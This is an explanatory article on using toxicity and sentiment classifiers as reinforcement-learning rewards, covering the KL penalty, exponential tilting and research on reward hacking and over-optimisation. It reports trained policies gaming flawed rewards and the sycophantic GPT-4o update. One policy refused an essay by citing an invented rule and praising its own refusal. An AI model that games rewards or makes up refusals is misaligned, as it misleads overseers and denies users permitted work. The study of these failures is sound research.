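# What toxicity and sentiment classifiers reward when language models are trained on them

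## The classifiers, and how a score becomes a reward

A toxicity classifier is a machine-learning model that gives a text a numerical score for how likely readers are to find it rude, hateful or otherwise offensive. An affect classifier scores how positive or negative a text is (its sentiment), or how strongly it expresses a named emotion such as joy or anger. Companies and universities built the best-known classifiers to process human writing, for example to help moderators review comments or to tally opinions in reviews.

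People who train language models also use these classifiers to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model produces an output and receives a number, called the reward, and training then adjusts the model to make high rewards more likely. Paying people to rate every output is slow and expensive, whereas an off-the-shelf classifier (one already trained for another task) can score thousands of texts in minutes. But if the classifier scores a text higher than it deserves, the model still gets the higher reward, because nothing in the training distinguishes deserved scores from undeserved ones.

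### From comments to a probability

A toxicity classifier is a model trained to predict the labels that people gave to a collection of texts. Civil Comments, a comment-hosting platform that closed in 2017, supplied one of the largest public collections when it released 1.8 million of its users' comments. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, supported the labelling. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten annotators rated each comment, and more than a hundred rated some of them. The possible answers were "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", according to Hanu's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*. A comment's final label is the fraction of its annotators who called it toxic, so a comment that three out of ten called toxic is labelled 0.3. About 8% of the comments count as toxic.

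Fitting comes next. The model turns the text into a long list of numbers and boils these down to one raw score, the logit, which can be any number from very negative to very positive. A squashing function then maps the logit $z$ to a value between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to bring $p$ close to the label $t$, usually by minimizing the cross-entropy, $-[\,t\log p+(1-t)\log(1-p)\,]$. For a comment with the label 0.3, this error is smallest when $p$ is exactly 0.3. Training therefore pushes the model towards predicting what share of annotators would object to a comment. How strongly they would object affects the prediction only through the threshold chosen for "toxic".

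Perspective API, Jigsaw's free scoring service, was for years the standard tool in research. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". The score is the probability that a reader would see the comment that way. The service's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives the example of "You are an idiot", where a score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would call the comment toxic.

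A Perspective toxicity score estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a text that scores 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as toxic as one that scores 0.4. A petty insult that everybody recognises as an insult can score close to 1, while a veiled threat that half the readers miss should score around 0.5, even if the threat is far worse. Perspective's separate "severe toxicity" score is also a probability, in this case that a reader would find the text severely toxic. A language model rewarded for lowering these scores is therefore rewarded for writing text that fewer readers would object to, which overlaps with doing less harm but isn't the same.

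### The classifiers that researchers reach for

Perspective, which is due to close on 31 December 2026 (Jigsaw, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*), has been several different models under one name. In 2020 it was a convolutional neural network, a fairly simple design by later standards, that Jigsaw had trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that it had an AUC of 0.97. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*).

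That figure is for comments that people wrote, but a classifier used as a reward scores text that a language model wrote. Gehman and colleagues checked both kinds of text. Three of them judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. The sample was small, and GPT-2's prose was often muddled enough to puzzle human judges too, but the drop suggests that Perspective may be less reliable on text from a language model.

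Two years later, *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) described Jigsaw's replacement model. It works on the raw bytes of a text instead of a fixed vocabulary, so misspellings and emojis cause it less trouble. Jigsaw trained it on 38 million human-labelled records in 18 languages and a few rarer ones, with far more in English than in any other language. A 2020 paper and a 2023 paper that both took their reward from Perspective may well have used different reward models (a reward model is any learned model that supplies the reward).

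On an early page, Conversation AI, the research effort behind the service, advised against using it for automated moderation because the models make too many errors. It recommended using the service to help human moderators, commenters and readers. In reinforcement learning, the scores are used as rewards without a person reviewing each one.

Researchers who want a classifier they can run on their own machines often choose a hate-speech model based on RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model from 2019 that engineers adapt to classification. To build it, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020, *Learning from the Worst*) first trained a model on almost 469,000 entries from 11 existing English datasets of hateful and toxic text. Annotators then wrote entries that they hoped the model would misclassify, and the researchers trained a new model with those entries added. Four rounds of this produced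 about 41,000 new entries. The version in common use is the one that annotators tested in the fourth round, so its training data comes from the 11 datasets and the first three rounds.

The contest worked, up to a point. Annotators fooled the first model with 54.7% of their entries and the last with 27.7%, even though they had become better at it. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors, the last model got 95% right, against 77% for the Perspective of the time. (The annotators had seen hints about weaknesses much like those HateCheck probes, so the comparison flatters the new model somewhat.)

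On paper, the model detects hate, which is narrower than toxicity. Vidgen and colleagues define hate as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, gender or sexual orientation, and they exclude abuse of men, white people and heterosexuals. A rude remark about one person's character isn't hate under this definition. Yet Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, which documents a tool built on the same model, shows the sentence "he is a douchebag" with a score of 0.86. The older datasets, which mixed toxicity with hate, may explain that score. Anyone who uses this model as a reward gets an undocumented blend of the paper's definition and Perspective's.

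Detoxify is a set of three publicly available models that Laura Hanu built at the company Unitary in 2020. The "original" model was trained on Wikipedia comments, the "unbiased" model on Civil Comments, and the "multilingual" model on both. The names come from Jigsaw's three public competitions. "Unbiased" describes the aim of the second, which was to reduce errors on comments that mention social groups.

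For sentiment, the usual training data is a collection of film reviews from the website IMDb. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained DistilBERT, a small and fast language model, on the reviews and their sentiment labels, and used its estimate of how positive a text is as the reward. The labels come from the star rating each reviewer gave the film, so they record the writer's opinion of the film, whereas toxicity labels record readers' reactions to the text.

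The simplest affect scorer in use is VADER, which C. J. Hutto and Eric Gilbert published in 2014. It uses a list of about 7,500 words, emoticons and abbreviations rather than a trained model. Each entry has an average rating from human judges for how positive or negative it is, and a few rules adjust the total for things like negation and exclamation marks.

### One step of training

In this setting, a language model that continues the text it receives is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every possible output. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, which includes the following step.

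1. The program draws a prompt from a dataset, say the first half of a sentence from the web.
2. The policy writes a continuation, picking one token after another at random according to its probabilities.
3. The classifier scores the continuation, and the program converts the score into a reward. In the plain version the reward goes to the last token and every earlier token gets zero.
4. The program updates the policy. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. A helper network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward to expect from there on. Where the outcome beats the estimate, PPO makes the policy's choices more probable. Where it falls short, PPO makes them less probable. A built-in limit keeps each change small.

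The loop then repeats with new prompts, typically for thousands of rounds. The classifier stays frozen throughout, so if the policy drifts into an odd style that scores well, the reward does not correct it.

Some restraint has to come from elsewhere, and in most recipes it's a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, training raises this quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

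Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, and $y$ is an output. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable weights, and $\pi_0$ is the model as it was before this training began. The reward for output $y$ is $r(x,y)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, so the first term is the average reward over many prompts and many sampled outputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

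$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

In practice the program subtracts the penalty token by token. Suppose the starting model gave some word a probability of 0.05 and the policy now gives it 0.20. The log of the ratio is $\log 4\approx1.39$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the word lowers the reward by about 0.14. Whether that's a lot depends on the scale of the reward, which is one reason a value of $\beta$ from one recipe means little in another. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, a few such words can cancel the classifier's entire reward.

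Ramamurthy and colleagues tested the effect of removing the penalty by training a small GPT-2 to continue film reviews as positively as possible. They tracked the sentiment score and the perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a reference language model (higher usually means less natural). Before training, the model scored 0.489 for sentiment with a perplexity of 32.2. PPO with the penalty raised the sentiment to 0.602 and the perplexity only to 33.8. Without the penalty, the sentiment rose to 0.838 and the perplexity to 41.9. The penalty therefore keeps the policy near ordinary language, but it does so by giving up most of the possible gain in sentiment, regardless of which part of that gain was worth having.

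The same classifiers also serve as filters. A filter keeps or discards a finished text by comparing its score with a cut-off. Training with a reward instead uses the score to update the model's weights, which changes what the model writes next.

### Turning a score into a reward

The objective leaves open what exactly $r$ should be, and recipes differ more than one might expect.

A widely available example comes from TRL, an open-source library for this kind of training from the company Hugging Face. *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* uses TRL to train models from 2021 with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, with the RoBERTa hate-speech model as the reward. It takes its prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, which includes Perspective scores, and keeps only those that score above 0.3. Each prompt is 10 to 15 tokens long, and the policy adds 30 tokens. The recipe therefore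 uses Perspective scores to select the prompts and the RoBERTa model, which is based on a different definition of toxicity, to score the answers.

The cut-off is there because language models rarely write anything the classifier scores as toxic. When Hugging Face tested four models on a sample of the prompts, the average toxicity score was 0.016 for GPT-2 and 0.020 for GPT-Neo 125M, the highest of the four. If nearly every output gets close to the maximum reward, the model can learn almost nothing from the rewards. Harsher prompts produce toxic outputs more often, so the rewards vary more.

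The same scarcity probably explains the choice of reward. The RoBERTa model produces two logits, one for "neutral" and one for "toxic", and the probability of "neutral" depends on the gap between them. Hugging Face tried using that probability and the logarithm of the toxicity score as rewards, but settled on the raw "neutral" logit because training then converged much more smoothly. The page gives no reason for this, but one possible reason is that the logit can still rise substantially when the probability is already close to 1. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 requires the gap between the logits to grow from about 4.6 to 6.9. That adds only 0.009 to a reward equal to the probability, a change easily lost in sampling noise, but it can add as much as 2.3 to a reward equal to the "neutral" logit.

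The drawback of using the logit is that it has no upper limit. The probability can't exceed 1, so a policy has little left to gain once a text is clearly harmless. With the logit, the policy can keep gaining reward by making harmless text more like what the classifier scores as neutral, long after readers would stop noticing a difference. The models trained with this recipe did end up with lower toxicity scores, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the reward came from changes readers wouldn't notice.

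Wu and colleagues took Perspective as their reward and kept the probability. Their policy was GPT-2 large, writing up to 48 tokens per prompt. In the first of two versions, the reward for a whole text $y$ is

$$r(y)=1-\mathrm{Perspective}(y)$$

and it arrives at the end. In the second version they queried Perspective after each sentence and rewarded the change:

$$r_j=\mathrm{Perspective}(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})-\mathrm{Perspective}(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

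where $y_j$ is the $j$-th sentence. Say a text has three sentences, and its running score is 0.05 after the first, 0.60 after the second and 0.45 after the third. The whole-text reward is 0.55, and the program can't tell from it which sentence did the damage. The sentence-level rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.15 (counting an empty text as 0), and they point straight at the second sentence.

When the sentence-level rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving minus the final score. Both versions therefore give the same text the same total reward, apart from a constant, but they give it at different times. In the example, the third sentence earned +0.15 for diluting the insult before it, without retracting anything.

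The timing of the reward mattered a good deal. Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt, took the worst Perspective score among them, and averaged over prompts. The untrained model scored 0.192. The whole-text reward lowered this to 0.130, and the sentence-level reward lowered it to 0.081. Perplexity rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the whole-text reward, but only to 9.77 with the sentence-level one. Since Perspective provided both the reward and the evaluation scores, the toxicity figures show how well each version raised its own reward, not whether readers would have noticed the same improvement. The perplexity figures come from a separate model, so they don't have that problem.

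Even when a text gets a single reward at the end, researchers have to choose how much credit earlier tokens receive. Ramamurthy and colleagues reduced the reward by 5% for each token back from the end, so the first token in a 48-token text would receive only about 9% of it. When they gave all tokens full credit instead, the sentiment score was slightly higher (0.651 against 0.602), but perplexity rose from 33.8 to 41.0, almost as much as when they removed the KL penalty.

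### How studies measure the result

Most work on toxicity reports two numbers that Gehman and colleagues introduced with their dataset. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and cut each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all.

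Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. The threshold is "at least 0.5" in the paper but "above 0.5" in its code, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues noticed in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88.

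Both measures reflect a model's worst outputs, so they can make it seem more toxic than a single output would. If every continuation independently had a 3% chance of crossing 0.5, the chance that at least one of 25 would do so is $1-0.97^{25}$, or about 53%. A maximum over four continuations, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, will generally be lower than a maximum over 25 from the same model, so the two aren't directly comparable.

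Comparing results from different years is also unreliable. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the original prompts through Perspective again. The service had scored 21,744 of them as toxic in 2020, but it now scored only 11,676 of the same prompts as toxic. They also rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method published a few months earlier, and its expected maximum toxicity dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. That drop is larger than the improvement some methods achieve by training, and it came entirely from an update to the classifier. They advise rescoring every text in a comparison at the same time and stating the date.

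## How training magnifies a classifier's rare mistakes

A classifier's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of texts. An accuracy of 99% may well be enough for sorting readers' comments, but reinforcement learning changes the texts being classified. It makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score high only because the classifier is wrong about them. A mistake that affected one text in a hundred before training can affect most of them afterwards. In that case, the accuracy measured before training no longer applies to the model's outputs.

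How much training magnifies a classifier's mistakes depends on how often the starting model writes the misjudged outputs, how much extra reward they get, and how strong the KL penalty is. We can calculate the end point exactly for the penalised objective.

### The end point of training with a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. Training then raises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

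Because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The values in the denominator don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, $Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

With this definition the objective equals $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when the policy equals $\pi^*$. This policy is the starting model with every output's probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, which is called exponential tilting. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives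 the same formula, except that its $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.

For any two outputs $a$ and $b$, the formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

So only the gap between two rewards matters, and its effect is exponential.

Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of the starting model's outputs, and the classifier gives those outputs a "harmless" logit of 6 and all others a logit of 2. With the logit as the reward and $\beta=1$, the outputs with the phrase have a total weight of $0.01\times e^6\approx4.03$, and the rest have $0.99\times e^2\approx7.32$. The phrase's share rises to $4.03/11.35$, or about 36%. If the reward is the probability instead, the two rewards are 0.998 and 0.881, and the share hardly changes.

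| Reward | $\beta$ | Gap between the rewards | Factor applied to the phrase's odds | Final share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 4 | 55 | 36% |
| Logit | 0.5 | 4 | 2,981 | 97% |
| Probability | 1 | 0.117 | 1.12 | 1.1% |
| Probability | 0.029 | 0.117 | 55 | 36% |

Now suppose that every output with the phrase is in fact offensive and that the classifier is right about all the others. It correctly classifies 99% of the starting model's outputs. After training on the logit, the same classifier correctly classifies 64% of the policy's outputs with $\beta=1$ and 3% with $\beta=0.5$.

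The probability did better here because it flattens out near 1. But the last row of the table shows that a small enough $\beta$ removes this protection. A reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the odds of one output against another by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta=1$ but about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. The flattening still limits how much the policy gains from finding phrases with even higher logits. If it finds another phrase with a logit of 10, the logit reward with $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of that phrase against the first by 55, while the probability reward with $\beta=0.029$ multiplies them by only 1.09.

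Saturation also slows training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if a reward varies little across the outputs a policy is likely to write, training is slow no matter how accurate the reward is. They also proved that training on a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training on a very inaccurate one that varies more. In the example, the probability reward has less than a thousandth of the logit's variance. Scaling up the probability would increase its variance but also widen the gaps that $\beta$ was supposed to limit.

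### Three sources of undeserved reward

The formula describes an ideal end point. Real training works from samples and stops after a limited number of steps, so experiments have to show what happens in practice. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, traced undeserved rewards to three sources:

- **Systematic mislabelling.** Annotators get a whole group of texts wrong in the same way. If they carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective negotiation, length itself earns a reward.
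- **Naturally occurring spurious correlation.** A pattern goes with good labels in the training data but doesn't make a text good. For example, every translation containing "united nations" might happen to be a good one.
- **Outputs unlike the training data.** The classifier never saw texts of this kind, so nothing in its training fixed what score they should get.

Pang and colleagues tested each source with Sudoku puzzles, because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. The generator, a tiny language model, received the first 36 to 80 cells of a grid and had to write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

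For the mislabelling test, the researchers trained the classifier on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Among those labelled valid, they planted 500 invalid grids, 0.05% of all the data. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier correctly classified 99.3% of the grids in a held-out test. But when shown 1,000 complete invalid grids ending in 7, it classified every one as valid.

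They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Fewer than 15% of its grids were valid at any point in training, and about 85% ended in 7. The average reward still rose above 0.8, which should mean that more than 80% were valid. For a baseline generator trained only to imitate the 500,000 grids labelled valid, including the planted errors, 74.7% of the grids were valid.

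Exponential tilting can't fully explain this result. Valid grids also score close to 1, so the ideal end point should still consist mostly of valid grids. More likely, a network with 43,000 weights learns to write a 7 in the last cell much more easily than it learns to solve Sudoku. In *Lecture 9* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert similarly guesses that reinforcement learning "will always optimize the easiest objective to move". He is discussing an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings outweighed the main rewards and the model began to validate nearly anything users told it.

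For the second Sudoku test, the researchers picked 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids at random, all correctly labelled. A valid grid never repeats a number in its last row, but 99.9% of the invalid ones did, so checking the last row was almost enough to tell them apart. The classifier reached 99.9% accuracy. During the first 1,500 steps of its training, the generator wrote about 133,000 grids without a repeat in the last row, and 92.8% of them were invalid. Those invalid grids earned an average reward of 0.983, barely less than the 0.999 for valid ones.

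In the third test, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier was 96.5% accurate. It wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number. The generator's reward again rose above 0.8, even though fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

The same thing happened with real language. Pang and colleagues trained a reward on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked the errors, and it scored each token by whether it looked correct. The experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") as correct, and during training the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 23.1 for the supervised model and never exceeded 21.0 for the models trained on this reward. Another run favoured "in accordance with", and a third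 favoured "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data but was marked correct about 95% of the time. One output said that 66 countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus".

Learned rewards also failed on kinds of text that were rare or missing in their training data. BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, had seen almost no long, repetitive translations. When it served as the reward for German-to-English translation, it gave long translations full of repeated phrases an average score of 42.7 and long translations with little repetition 42.3. Long translations became more repetitive during training, while the overall BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5. In a summarising task, the reward was a classifier that checked whether a summary was faithful to its articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's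 training data had seven tokens, but more than 90% of the trained model's summaries had at most two.

The models were small, and in the Sudoku tests Pang and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest reward, which favours this kind of failure. They set out to show that the failure can happen, not to measure how often it does. None of the rewards was a toxicity or affect classifier. Still, off-the-shelf classifiers seem especially vulnerable to unfamiliar outputs, because their training data did not include the policy's writing.

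Large commercial models can also be affected. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions also grew at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without the Nerdy instructions, where this reward didn't apply.

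### Which rewards are hackable

Gaining a high reward by exploiting its errors is known as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when it is possible. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average amounts that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions, say a classifier's score and the thing it is supposed to measure. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

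$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score but makes the real result worse. The Sudoku generator seems to have made this kind of switch.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, if every possible policy is allowed, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the simplest version of the argument, suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value. They then agree on a best policy and a worst one. A mixed policy can flip a weighted coin and follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. For any other policy, there is a weighting under each reward that makes the mixed policy earn as much as that policy. If the two weightings differed, a mixed policy weighted halfway between them would beat the other policy under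 one reward and lose to it under the other, which would make the rewards hackable. The weightings must therefore match for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem also covers smaller sets of policies, as long as they have some "volume". The policies within a given KL distance of a language model form such a set, so limiting that distance can't make an imperfect reward unhackable.

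An incomplete reward can more easily avoid ranking a worse policy above a better one when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A reward for cleaning only the attic does rank a worse plan higher, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

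No toxicity classifier ranks all possible policies exactly as readers would, so even a very good one is hackable under this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still treats the definition as canonical but notes how strict it is. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition doesn't distinguish a reward that fails after a few training steps from one that holds up for a long time, so we need measurements to tell them apart.

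### How much optimisation a reward can take

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters to make the measurements affordable. They used the gold model to label pairs of outputs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy for a small model's score and tracked the gold score, using both PPO and best-of-n, which means sampling $n$ outputs and keeping the one that scores highest.

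In both cases the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a'-b'\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ in the best-of-n formula differ between reward models. $a$ is the initial gain per unit of distance $d$, and $b$ determines how quickly errors reduce that gain as $d$ grows. The gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$, and the gain is gone by $d=a/b$. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The gold score peaked higher with reward models that were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better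 than chance.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy earns high scores on new prompts too, so checking the same score on held-out prompts won't reveal the problem.

How much optimisation is safe depends on how much data the reward model has learned from, and more data helps surprisingly little. In a mathematical model by Aouad and colleagues, the best achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The sensible allowance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and doubling the data adds just $\log 2\approx0.69$ to it. They tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.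 With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. (They used best-of-n and a direct calculation of the tilted distribution, and didn't train a policy.)

The allowance in their model also shrinks when fewer of the labelled texts are relevant to a given prompt. It is probably smaller for off-the-shelf classifiers, because their labelled texts are mostly readers' comments and film reviews.

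Test scores can also be a poor guide to which reward will hold up. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to grade answers from 0 to 9 as a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, would. Some of these judges graded immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 out of 100 for agreement with the large model, slightly above the 85.9 of a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning. But the two behaved very differently as rewards. All the policies trained on judges without reasoning ended up with high grades from their own judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b, though this took longer with larger judges.

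Policies trained on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges earned high grades from gpt-oss-120b without answering well. Asked for an essay on good habits, one policy refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note saying that the refusal was correct. This tactic earned high grades from gpt-oss-120b and, on a public benchmark, from GPT-4.1. The policy had only 8 billion parameters, but it beat the benchmark's reference system about 90% of the time in creative writing. A high grade from a separate, stronger judge therefore doesn't prove that the outputs are good, and someone has to read them.

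### When the KL penalty fails to help

The KL penalty, the usual defence against this, penalises helpful and harmful changes of the same size equally. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if the reward is wrong, staying close to the starting model still means optimising a wrong reward, only within a smaller region.

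Gao and colleagues varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early. That is useful if the policy stops before the gold score peaks, but the penalty didn't improve the score at any given distance. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

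Later tests support this. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the policy hacked the reward every time. In the BLEURT experiment by Pang and colleagues, the repetition remained a problem even with large penalties. A strong enough penalty would stop any policy from changing, but would also stop it from learning anything useful. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on human preferences.

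The *Wasserstein* paper cites two 2025 recipes that omit the penalty when training models to reason. One used rule-based rewards, which leave less room for this kind of error than a learned classifier does, so its success is weak evidence that a toxicity reward is safe without a penalty.

In theory, the KL penalty can also fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of the true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare, a policy can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and performing no better. Suppose one output in a million earns an undeserved reward of 1,000. Making such outputs a thousand times more common raises the average reward by about 1 without improving the outputs, yet the policy barely moves from the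 starting model, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006.

If extreme errors are much rarer than that (light-tailed) and unrelated to the true value, Kwa and colleagues proved that the best policy under the penalty does improve the true value. They also proved that weakening the penalty can then improve the true value without limit, provided it has no upper limit. However, they doubt that errors are unrelated to the true value in practice.

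Kwa and colleagues also checked two reward models trained on preferences, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text with extreme rewards found a string that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the starting model was extremely unlikely to write it. Writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the average reward. The catastrophic case is impossible with a bounded reward, such as a probability, but remains possible with a raw logit. The results from these two reward models don't show how heavy the tails of a toxicity classifier's logits are.

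## How classifiers judge texts by single words

Training a language model on a classifier's scores magnifies the classifier's mistakes. Many of the mistakes that toxicity and affect classifiers make come from lexical shortcuts, where a classifier scores a text by particular words, regardless of the meaning of the whole text. A friendly remark that contains a swear word can get a high toxicity score, while a contemptuous remark in polite words can score close to zero.

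### How a word gets its own weight

The shortcut is easiest to see in a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. It gives each word $w$ a fixed weight $s_w$ and adds up the weights:

$$z=b+\sum_{w\in\text{text}} s_w$$

Here $z$ is the logit, and $b$ reflects how common toxic texts are overall. One classic method, naive Bayes, sets the weights by comparing how often a word appears under each label:

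$$s_w=\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{toxic})}{P(w\mid\text{not toxic})}$$

If 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, then $b=\log(0.08/0.92)\approx-2.44$. A swear word that appears in 20% of toxic comments and 1% of the others has a weight of $\log 20\approx3.0$. Adding it to an otherwise neutral comment raises the logit to about 0.55 and the estimated probability of toxicity from 8% to 63%.

The 63% figure is correct for comments with that word as a group. But this classifier can't pick out the 37% that are harmless, because it gives the word the same weight in an insult as in an expression of delight.

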